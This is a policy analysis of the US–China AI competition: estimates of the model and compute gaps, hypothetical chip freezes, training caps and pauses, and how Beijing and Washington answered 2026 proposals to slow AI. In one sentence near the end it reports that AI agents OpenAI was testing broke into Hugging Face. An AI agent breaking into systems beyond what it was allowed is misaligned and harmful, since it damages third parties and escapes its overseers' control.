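Most estimates of the lag in months rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Epoch AI finds that, on this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. McGuire put the lag at eight months. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated six to seven months in December 2026, and Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* estimated three to six in October.

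Some of this variation comes from how the lag is calculated. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. An analyst can measure the lag from the nearest American model scoring above it, the nearest one scoring below it, or a smooth curve through all the American models, and the three methods give different results.

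The most quoted figure comes from Stanford HAI, which found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that the number comes from Arena, a ranking in which users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) gives the scores as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the leading Chinese model.

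Arena's ratings work like chess ratings and have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means very little. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the models the same number of points apart but shrink the percentage gap to 1.6 per cent. On the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means users should prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That is a narrow lead in user preference, and it does not show how the models compare on the hardest tasks.

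Chinese state media like to cite these percentages. Global Times cited Stanford's figure as a reason American companies might be anxious, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent in October. Western analysts have also reported small gaps. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in July, down from between 10 and 15 per cent over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate the two sides' models at parity, though they also judge that the United States and its allies dominate semiconductors and cloud computing.

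The argument was most intense over Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. Axios based the headline of *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) on the launch, but acknowledged that newer American systems could restore some of the lead. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the latest American models.

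On almost any measure, Chinese models are closer to the frontier than one would expect from China's chips. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that a 16-fold lead in training compute should put American models about 13 months ahead, but that their real lead is about six and a half months. It attributed the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. 80,000 Hours compares the effect to China having four times as many chips. These figures are consistent if each doubling of the compute ratio adds about three months to the American lead.

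The lead that matters for a slowdown may therefore be larger than six or seven months. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American ones. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China could do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from American models, smuggled chips and espionage. They think the better question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

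### Whether the gap is widening

The gap in chips probably widened in 2026. On the figures above, China held about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei's output adds about 0.9 million, and smugglers would add 0.5 million if they kept up their 2025 pace. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards to use for AI. Counting each card as a full H100 overstates its contribution, because the cards fall under export limits that the H100 exceeds. Even with that overcount, the total comes to about 4.2 million, or 2.3 times the stock a year earlier.

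Epoch put 660,000 H100-equivalents at 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million. Adding 38 million from American designers would make the stock 2.7 times as large. This rough sum omits rented chips and smaller Chinese designers, so the margin is thin. The result is consistent with Epoch's finding that the share of compute owned by Chinese companies has fallen over time.

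The gap could be widening despite several signs of Chinese progress. Fudan University reports that Chinese AI chips made up more than 41 per cent of shipments within China in 2025, and Stanford HAI describes Huawei's share of world compute as small but growing. Huawei was replacing Nvidia chips that China could no longer buy, so its growth did not mean China as a whole was gaining on the United States.

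Epoch expects China's domestic chip production to fall further behind. Huawei's most powerful chip has about half the performance of an H100, and the performance gap per chip between Huawei and Nvidia will, on paper, grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's largest known data centre, in Inner Mongolia, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and will hold 141,000 in early 2028. Its present capacity is 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

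American export policy could narrow the gap faster than Huawei can. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, so 750,000 of them would nearly match Huawei's output for the year. None had shipped because Washington required buyers to use them inside China while Beijing told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

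Stricter enforcement would widen the gap. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent after Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks curbs on distillation and foreign rental could widen the model gap to nine months. McGuire thinks much tighter export controls could widen it to 18 or 24 months.

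Beijing will judge a limit by its own expectations. McGuire says China believes it can overcome the gap. If he is right, Chinese leaders will rate their prospects without an agreement higher than these estimates justify and will be slower to accept a freeze.

### A hypothetical freeze on chips

People who want to slow AI down mainly propose four kinds of limit. Governments could cap the compute used in any one training run or the total number of chips in each country. They could agree to pause training more capable models. Or the leading country could slow down alone for as long as its lead allows.

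A cap on total chips most resembles a limit on warheads, and it could be a freeze, a proportional cut, an equal ceiling or a reduction by the leader. Its effect depends on how fast each side would otherwise have grown. In the following hypothetical, the leading power starts with 10 arbitrary units of compute and the trailing power with 2, a ratio of 5 to 1, and the limit lasts two years.

If the leading power's stock would have tripled each year and the trailing power's would have multiplied by 2.5, they would end with 90 units and 12.5 units. If the leading power's stock would only have doubled each year while the trailing power's tripled, they would end with 40 and 18.

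| Limit on total chips | Gap would have widened | Gap would have closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90 to 12.5 (7.2 to 1) | 40 to 18 (2.2 to 1) |
| Freeze | 10 to 2 (5 to 1) | 10 to 2 (5 to 1) |
| Halving both | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 20 | 20 to 12.5 (1.6 to 1) | 20 to 18 (1.1 to 1) |
| Leader's descent | 2 to 2 (1 to 1) | 2 to 2 (1 to 1) |

Suppose again that the trailing power loses one point for each point on the ratio. A freeze would then gain it 2.2 points if the gap was widening and lose it 2.8 if the gap was closing. The present looks more like the widening case. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and Stanford HAI puts growth in the world's total stock at 3.3 times a year since 2022. China's computing power would grow faster than that of the United States, as in the closing case,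 only with something like large H200 sales or a long American slowdown.

This reverses the nuclear case, where China was catching up. If the compute gap is widening, the ratio is more of a reason for the United States than for China to refuse a freeze on chips. In the hypothetical, the leading power would also give up 80 units of growth, and the trailing power only 10.5.

Negotiators would have to decide what counts as a country's chips. A freeze on chips within each country's borders would favour China, because Chinese companies could keep renting more chips in Malaysia. A freeze that counted chips by who uses them would cover those rentals, but inspectors would need customer records from cloud companies around the world.

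### Capping each training run

An equal cap on training runs would close the gap in run size but leave the larger gap in total compute. Suppose that in the same hypothetical each side can put a quarter of its chips into its largest run. The leading power's run would use 2.5 units and the trailing power's 0.5. If a treaty capped every run at 0.5 units, both could train models of the same size, but the leading power would still have 10 units in total and the trailing power 2, enough for 20 such runs at once against four.

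Of the four designs, freezing each side's largest run and halving both would each keep the 5-to-1 ratio between them. An equal ceiling of 1 unit would let the trailing power double its largest run but require the leading power to cut its own by more than half. A leader's descent, with a cap of 0.5 units, would bring the leading power down to its rival's current level. None of these limits would change the ratio of total chips, which would still depend on how fast each country bought them.

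A substantial amount of AI compute is used outside the largest training runs, and Epoch AI points out that much of the world's total is used outside the top AI companies. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, fell from 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent by late 2026. Over the same period, post-training, which refines the model afterwards, rose from about 5 per cent to a projected 55. A cap that counted only pre-training would therefore miss most of what these companies do to improve their models.

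The leading power could use the rest of its chips in ways the trailing power could not match. Parrack argues that more compute lets a country run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel, and more AI workers across its economy and, if needed, its military. If so, a cap on training runs would look fair to both sides but leave the United States most of its advantage, so Washington might accept it more readily than Beijing.

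### Pausing

The campaign group Pause AI wants an international pause enforced by a treaty that China also signs. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes this position and calls Pause AI the most extreme organisation in this part of the debate.

The effect of a pause on the gap would depend on its wording. If each country had to stop training new frontier models on the day of signature, the pause would be a freeze, leaving Chinese models about seven months behind. A ban on training anything more capable than the best existing model would be an equal ceiling, because Chinese companies could keep improving their models until they reached the American level. A leader's descent would require American companies to withdraw their best models until the rest matched Chinese ones. A proportional cut is hard to define because capability scores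 such as Arena's have no zero from which to take a percentage.

A pause on training would not limit chips unless the treaty also covered them. In the widening case above, the leading power would have 90 units to the other's 12.5 after a two-year pause, and could resume training with a larger advantage than it had before.

### Slowing down within the lead

The most prominent proposal of 2026, Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, would not begin with a treaty. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and global cooperation. In a line Qian quotes, he wrote, "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have". He argued that if American companies slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

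Amodei also wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" to give companies more time to slow down. Global Times notes that he urged Washington to strengthen chip export controls and crack down on distillation. His company, Anthropic, has an interest in both measures, since Chinese developers compete with it and copy its models. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had argued that America's main task was to avoid squandering the advantage it already had.

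Of the four designs, this is closest to a leader's descent, although the leader stops before reaching the trailing power's level. How long it could last depends on whether Chinese companies slow down too. Suppose the American lead is seven months and American companies halve their speed. If Chinese companies kept their present pace, they would catch up after 14 months. If they fell to three-quarters of it, because they had fewer new American models to learn from, they would need 28 months. If they also halved their speed, they would never catch up. These speeds are hypothetical, but ChinaTalk also argues that Chinese companies' progress depends partly on American models. It concludes that restricting American companies' compute, or their use of AI in research, would remove a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

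One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so a company that gives up some of its chips loses proportionally less ground. By the Institute for Progress's figures, halving American compute would shorten the US lead by about three months.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that lets companies build models at full speed but makes them wait longer before release. If American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese companies would wait six more months to learn from it. The real gap would probably hold and might widen, but the public might see little change in it because they would be comparing Chinese models with older American ones.

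Months are an awkward unit for measuring the lead under any of these schemes. McGuire says that AI models' hacking ability doubles every four months, so an eight-month lead is a fourfold difference in ability. If both countries slowed by half, the same difference would take 16 months to cover, and the lead would seem to have doubled even though neither side had gained on the other.

No one has said how large a lead would be enough. Qian put the question to people in Washington who favoured widening the lead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. Amodei's proposal would narrow the gap in models without asking China to sign anything, but the export controls that go with it would widen the gap in chips. Each doubling of the compute ratio would then give American companies about three more months to slow down.

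## How Beijing and Washington have answered proposals to limit AI

Beijing replied to Amodei's proposal within two days but did not say whether China would slow down. As far as is publicly known, neither government has offered the other a cap on compute or on frontier models. Guesses about what China would accept therefore have to rely on a few rounds of talks, one narrow agreement and many public remarks.

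### Chip controls and nuclear launch, 2023–2024

Biden's aides hoped that his November 2023 meeting with Xi would produce a joint commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders order a launch. The two sides did not even agree to hold formal discussions, according to *Too Much Too Soon*, published by the national security outlet Lawfare. *Too Much Too Soon* suggests that the offer may have looked worthless to China because the United States had already made the same promise on its own in 2022 and would concede nothing new. Another possibility is "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Other governments also hesitated, and that autumn the United States deleted a similar commitment from its declaration on military AI so that more states would endorse the rest.

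In May 2024 the two governments met in Geneva for the only official AI safety dialogue of Biden's presidency. McGuire writes that the Americans sent technical experts, who outlined the greatest shared risks, and the Chinese sent diplomats, who complained about export controls on chips. The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) goes further and reports that the Chinese officials refused to discuss safety at all until the United States lifted the controls. The difference matters because a delegation that complains may still be willing to talk. McGuire was in a good position to know what happened, but he wants tighter controls, and The Economist's sources are unnamed. A Chinese participant might describe the meeting differently.

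On either version, the Chinese diplomats in Geneva wanted the United States to stop holding China below the American level. Washington could do that by changing its export rules, so the request was more practical than Fu Cong's demand in 2020 that the United States come down to China's level in nuclear arms, which Fu himself expected Washington to reject. The Biden administration still did not grant the Geneva request.

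Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was close to what the Americans had wanted a year earlier. The agreement applied equally to both sides, required no inspectors and took away nothing that either military is known to have wanted. It was a conduct rule, like the 1996 test ban, but much easier for China to accept. McGuire thinks the agreement was sensible but "likely a class of one", because he sees no other military capability in which both governments would willingly do without AI.

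### Washington turns against limits

Trump's second administration had little interest in any limits on AI. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, treat the speech as the start of a public commitment to win an AI race. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section that mentions the speech, but the speech is on the public record.) In July 2025 the American and Chinese governments published AI plans within days of each other. The American plan was titled *Winning the Race*. China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

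American officials continued to talk about winning in AI in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the *Wall Street Journal* in April that if the United States did not win, "it's game over". But Anthropic announced that month that its new model, Mythos, was too good at finding flaws in cyber-defences to release to the public. *The Economist* reported that by May the administration was considering making developers submit new models for government vetting. Such vetting would be a domestic check on American companies and would not commit the United States to anything abroad.

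Some Chinese diplomats and experts were more open to slowing AI development than American officials were. The Economist reports that Chinese diplomats had floated "pausing" it. At an event in the US Capitol in late April, Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for global efforts to regulate AI and even to slow its development.

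Observers disagree about how sincere China's stated worries about AI are. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told The Economist that they are performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad". The Economist adds that the documents DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, published with its v4 model omitted safeguards common in American laboratories. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, is more hopeful. It cites the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which China signed, and a Chinese expert's warning in 2025 of "existential risks" once large models begin to deceive. MIRI has reason to be hopeful, since the halt it wants could not work without China, but its examples do show that concern in China about AI risk predates the quarrels of 2026.

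At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In June, Chinese Premier Li Qiang warned a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian of growing risks of "losing control of technology" and of serious consequences if governance did not keep up (The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*). Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting on 15 June that China put risk prevention first in military AI, but he also called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University (2026).

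Xi gave the main speech, titled "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance", in Shanghai on 17 July (China's Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026)). He called for shared rules and technical standards. The published accounts of these speeches mention no proposed numbers, which China also avoids in its nuclear diplomacy.

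### The reply of 14 September

The exchange over slowing AI began during a dispute over distillation. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the charge had no basis in fact or law and that American companies also use the technique. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the charge, but said China was ready for the dialogue the two presidents had agreed to, on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*, a Korean commentary, gives a day-by-day account.

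Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly supported him. At the Foreign Ministry's briefing on 14 September, a reporter asked for China's view of the call to slow down and of Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Guo Jiakun answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He also said all parties should promote the "open and inclusive" development of AI.

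The English version makes this sound more dismissive of AI risk than the Chinese does. In Xinhua's Chinese report, Guo objects to spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事). Since the question had quoted Amodei on the threat from China, Guo was more likely defending China than denying that AI is dangerous. On the same day, China's cyberspace regulator published an updated AI safety framework, in which it warned of larger and more complex cyberattacks.

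Newspapers nevertheless reported that China had rejected the call. Vedomosti's *Китай отверг призывы американских разработчиков замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026), a Russian account based on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Beijing fears Washington will use AI safety to justify new restrictions on Chinese developers, and that it has shown no willingness to slow down voluntarily. This is probably a fair description of Chinese policy, but it goes further than Guo's words. He could have welcomed a slower pace while rejecting the export controls attached to it, but he did neither explicitly.

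On 15 September, Guo's ministry said that AI governance needed "true multilateralism" and that individual countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution alone. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* reports both this reply and the earlier one. Countries with no frontier AI have a real interest in how others develop it, but according to The Economist, America and China have 90 per cent of the world's frontier computing power. Most governments in a worldwide forum on limiting compute would therefore have very little of it to limit.

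### State media and scholars

China's state media were much blunter than its diplomats. A *Global Times* editorial on 13 September described Amodei's essay as "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", full of provisions to contain China (The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026)). Three days later the newspaper quoted Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, as saying, "When you are ahead and it gets harder to stay ahead ..." He did not expect any company to slow down. In the same article, Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the slowdown talk a face-saving excuse for companies whose investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead.

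Ma's argument has some force, since Amodei did say that American companies should slow down only as far as the American lead allows. But it explains his motive less well, because a company that wanted only to stop Chinese rivals from catching up could ask for export controls without offering to slow its own work.

Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, warned against using AI governance to "lock in existing technological advantages" or to hold other countries back (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Outside analysts had said Beijing objected to a nuclear freeze for the same reason, but China's official texts of 2019 and 2020 do not make this argument. Xin is an academic who was speaking to a state newspaper, and no ministry has adopted the phrase.

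Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Lianhe Zaobao that Amodei's measures could be justified on security and intellectual property grounds, but would become competition policy if they were ultimately judged by whether they delayed Chinese progress. He thinks both governments want safety but disagree about how it relates to development and who defines the rules. He suggested that they start cooperating on limited, verifiable risks that neither side wants to see. OhmyNews similarly argued that China objects more to an American company setting a limit on the speed of AI development than to the limit itself.

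### Trump, Xi and an agreement to talk

Trump, the president of the leading power, also rejected the proposal, and more directly. When reporters in Ireland asked him on 13 September whether the industry should slow down, he said "very negative forces" were describing dangers that would not happen. He said there could be guardrails, but that the United States had to beat China because "whoever wins AI, wins". Lianhe Zaobao's *中国外交部：散播AI威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* prints his remarks beside Guo's. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge. Bessent said AI companies should answer for what they build, but that staying ahead of China was important.

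The two governments still reached an agreement after Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The announcement did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline.

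China accepted a regular two-way dialogue and a crisis channel with the United States on AI, though it had resisted both on nuclear weapons. Three weeks later, Mao Ning again ruled out joining nuclear disarmament talks. The difference in subject may explain this, but the AI dialogue also required much less of China because it involved no reductions.

On 19 November, the day of the three-way nuclear declaration, Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). According to the Chinese account of their meeting, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the account describes no specific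 mechanism.

This is the reverse of 2020, when the leading power wanted limits and the trailing power refused. But it is limited evidence of how China would answer a future proposal, because Trump rejected worldwide rules and Xi asked for coordination between two countries, so they were not taking opposite sides on one proposal. China also risks very little by making this request while Washington opposes limits, because nobody will ask Xi to fill in the details. Similarly, it risks little by supporting no first use of nuclear weapons, since the United States shows no sign of adopting that policy.

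Trump's position makes sense if the American lead in chips is widening, because the United States would then lose more growth from a freeze than China would. His own explanation is that slowing down would let China pass the United States. He seems to mean American companies slowing alone, rather than a limit on both countries.

### "Development is paramount"

Amodei and Altman each published another essay on 30 November. Both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said the slowdown had been a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei proposed five principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement.

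Chinese experts answered that week at a Hong Kong forum organised by Tsinghua University, the National University of Singapore and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, according to a *South China Morning Post* report summarised by the Free Press Journal. He thought regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who runs a research institute on China's AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation.

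Gao and Gong agreed with Amodei more than the headlines suggest. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. A system that improves itself without human direction might well do both, so his restriction and Amodei's speed limit could cover some of the same systems. Gong wanted the law to require developers to report incidents. He also wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident so that the September channel could start working.

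Xue Lan, who moderated, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. In April he had joined a call to consider slowing AI. By December, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, he thought self-improvement had already begun in the industry, but put more weight on how models behave than on slowing their development. He may have changed his mind, but the difference may also reflect who made the proposal, because the April proposal was for a global effort and the December audience was responding to two American companies.

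The state of the dialogue was unclear by then. The White House had said the next meeting would take place by November, but Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up in Shenzhen. The delay is not unusual, since officials took two years to hold the nuclear talks that Biden and Xi discussed in 2021.

### Which arguments come from the nuclear refusals

Some of China's AI arguments repeat what its diplomats said about nuclear weapons in 2019 and 2020, but different people now make them.

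| Argument | Nuclear weapons, 2019–2020 | AI, 2024–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The gap is too large for joint limits | Officials' main reason | Not in the ministry's replies; state media call the gap small |
| The proposal is a ploy | Fu: cover for leaving New START | Global Times and the analysts it quotes |
| The stronger side wants supremacy | Geng at the UN | State media; a senior security official, in milder terms |
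| A limit would lock in the leader's advantage | Not in official texts | Xin Qiang, a scholar |
| The leader should move first | Fu: come down to China's level | Diplomats in Geneva: lift chip controls |
| A different forum is better | The five nuclear powers | All countries, through the UN |
| Counting would expose secrets | Fu: China must blur its numbers | Private worries about sharing safety data, reported by The Economist |
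| Development comes first | Not used | Gao Wen; officials, more gently |

The argument about disproportion has changed the most. Fu's case rested on China's weakness, but Chinese commentators on AI stress the country's strength, and *Global Times* treats the narrow gap between the two countries' best models as the reason Americans want a slowdown. A government that takes pride in nearly catching up can't easily argue that it is too far behind to accept limits. It could still argue this about compute, where the American lead is much larger, but the ministry has not done so in these replies.

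China's official statements on AI do mention inequality, as a gap between rich and poor countries. Mao Ning said in June that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries (Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026)). On the weekend Amodei published his September essay, Xi was in New Delhi offering the BRICS group of emerging economies an open-source AI community, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). China presents itself in nuclear diplomacy as a country with a small arsenal, but in AI it is one of the suppliers.

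That also changes how Chinese officials talk about responsibility. Fu assigned a "special and primary" duty to disarm to the two largest nuclear powers, which excused China. According to City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026), the defence minister, Dong Jun, called in September 2026 for more security dialogue on AI and other emerging fields. He also said major nations should take the lead in global security governance, and China can hardly exclude itself from that group.

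In October 2020 Geng said China would "never participate" in three-way nuclear negotiations. Nobody at the ministry has said the same about AI limits, possibly because no government has proposed any. Billingslea spoke for the American government, though he never named a ceiling, while Amodei runs a company, and the American president disagreed with him the next day. Guo's reply is therefore weaker evidence about China's eventual position than the 2020 refusals were.

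### Three explanations of Beijing's motives

McGuire thinks China's scepticism about nuclear arms control carries over to AI, and that Beijing would treat any agreement limiting its AI capabilities as arms control. He says leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Some believe that Soviet concessions to the Americans contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. In McGuire's view, Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about what terrorists might do with a dangerous model, and it joins safety talks to seek technology.

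McGuire also points out that China has never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He writes that American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance before the crisis, but signed agreements on a hotline and a partial test ban nine months after it. China had its own nuclear scare during its 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union, and no arms control with Moscow followed. China agreed to the AI incident channel without a crisis with the United States, although it did so two months after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McGuire's scepticism will look better founded if the channel never operates.

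Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and the physicist Michael Hochberg agree with McGuire that China can't be trusted to comply, but they think it wants an agreement. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party could have Chinese companies ignore it. They add that China, being behind in models and hardware, would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. They conclude that the United States should move as fast as possible and deny China the inputs it needs.

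Their evidence that China would cheat is mostly indirect. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, the Soviet record on arms control and China's conduct under trade agreements. The most relevant case would be the secret nuclear test that Washington accuses China of carrying out in 2020, but the accusation remains unproven. The events of September also fit their account badly. If Beijing wanted to slow the leader, Chinese officials might have been expected to encourage the offer by the leader's own companies to slow down. The offer came with tighter chip controls, which gave the officials a reason not to encourage it, but they could have praised the slowdown and attacked the controls, as diplomats often do.

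Their explanation is a better fit for the Chinese diplomats' suggestion of a pause and Xi's appeal in Shenzhen. But a government that is sincerely worried, or one that wants to look responsible compared with Trump, could have made the same remarks.

Tong Zhao, whose work on China's nuclear policy emphasises its leaders' insecurity, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. The magazine connects this scepticism with the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century, in which foreign powers extracted territory and trading rights from a weaker China. It says the memory of these treaties has made officials wary of deals that might slow China's development or lock it into "second-tier status". Xin's remark about locking in advantages and the Ministry of Commerce's insistence on equality are close to this view.

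McGuire thinks Beijing objects to being constrained, at least while it believes it can catch up, whereas Zhao thinks it objects to signing from a position of inferiority. If Zhao is right, China might accept the same limit once it felt equal. The nuclear case gives that idea little support so far, because China's answer did not change when the American lead in usable warheads fell by half. But the United States still leads 6 to 1, and that gap may be large enough to keep China wary.

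### What would tell them apart

Most of what China has done fits more than one of these explanations. For example, refusing inspectors would not show that China planned to cheat, because Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that an honest government might also refuse if inspectors could learn too much. Offers with different effects on the gap would help more in telling these explanations apart. The entries below are inferences from each analyst's arguments, and none of the analysts has made these forecasts.

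| Offer to China | If McGuire is right | If Dodge and Hochberg are right | If Zhao is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze on chips, while Beijing expects to catch up | Refuses | Signs and cheats | Refuses |
| Freeze on chips, once Beijing expects to fall further behind | Becomes willing to negotiate | Signs and cheats | Still reluctant |
| Equal ceiling well above China's present level | Wary, since it is still arms control | Signs and cheats | More willing than for a freeze |

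The middle row is the most useful. In that case, a freeze would leave China closer to the United States than it expected to be without one, so a government that simply compared the two outcomes would want the freeze. A government that refused would be giving more weight to the indignity of permanent second place than to the size of the gap. However, it is hard to know what Beijing expects. If it is more hopeful about closing the gap than Epoch AI's estimates justify, it could refuse today out of optimism, pride or both.

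Washington is not about to make any of these offers, so for now the evidence has to come from smaller signs, such as whom China sends if the dialogue meets. Technical experts would count against McGuire's view that China uses such talks to seek technology, while another delegation of diplomats with a list of export controls would support it. The agenda matters less, because even a government sincerely worried about AI could raise chip controls.

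China's treatment of its own companies would be better evidence, because a government that wanted only to slow the Americans would have no reason to hold back its own developers. Beijing has no comprehensive AI law yet, but confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one. Dodge and Hochberg's explanation would be harder to defend if outsiders could see Beijing enforcing a law that made Chinese developers report incidents, as Gong proposes, or restricted systems that rewrite their own goals, as Gao proposes.

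## Where AI differs from nuclear weapons in this bargain

Beijing has said too little about AI limits to show how it would respond to a real offer, and its nuclear record is only a partial guide. AI differs from nuclear weapons in how a limit that locked in a gap would harm the trailing power, what danger the limit would remove and what inspections would reveal. Some of these differences make refusal less likely.

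### How much is enough

A few hundred warheads that can survive an attack will deter a country with thousands, because a handful could destroy its largest cities. Beyond that point the ratio matters much less, so Fu Cong could say that China would never aspire to match the two larger arsenals. China would lose little security under a cap set above that point.

Nobody has identified a comparable point for AI. Dodge and Hochberg write that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one". If they are right, a model's military value depends on how it compares with the rival's. For example, a model that finds software flaws is most useful to a country whose rival cannot find and repair them first. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a review of historical cases by an American defence think tank, suggests why this is a problem for arms control, citing two scholars,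 Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who agree that states are least willing to restrict the weapons that work best.

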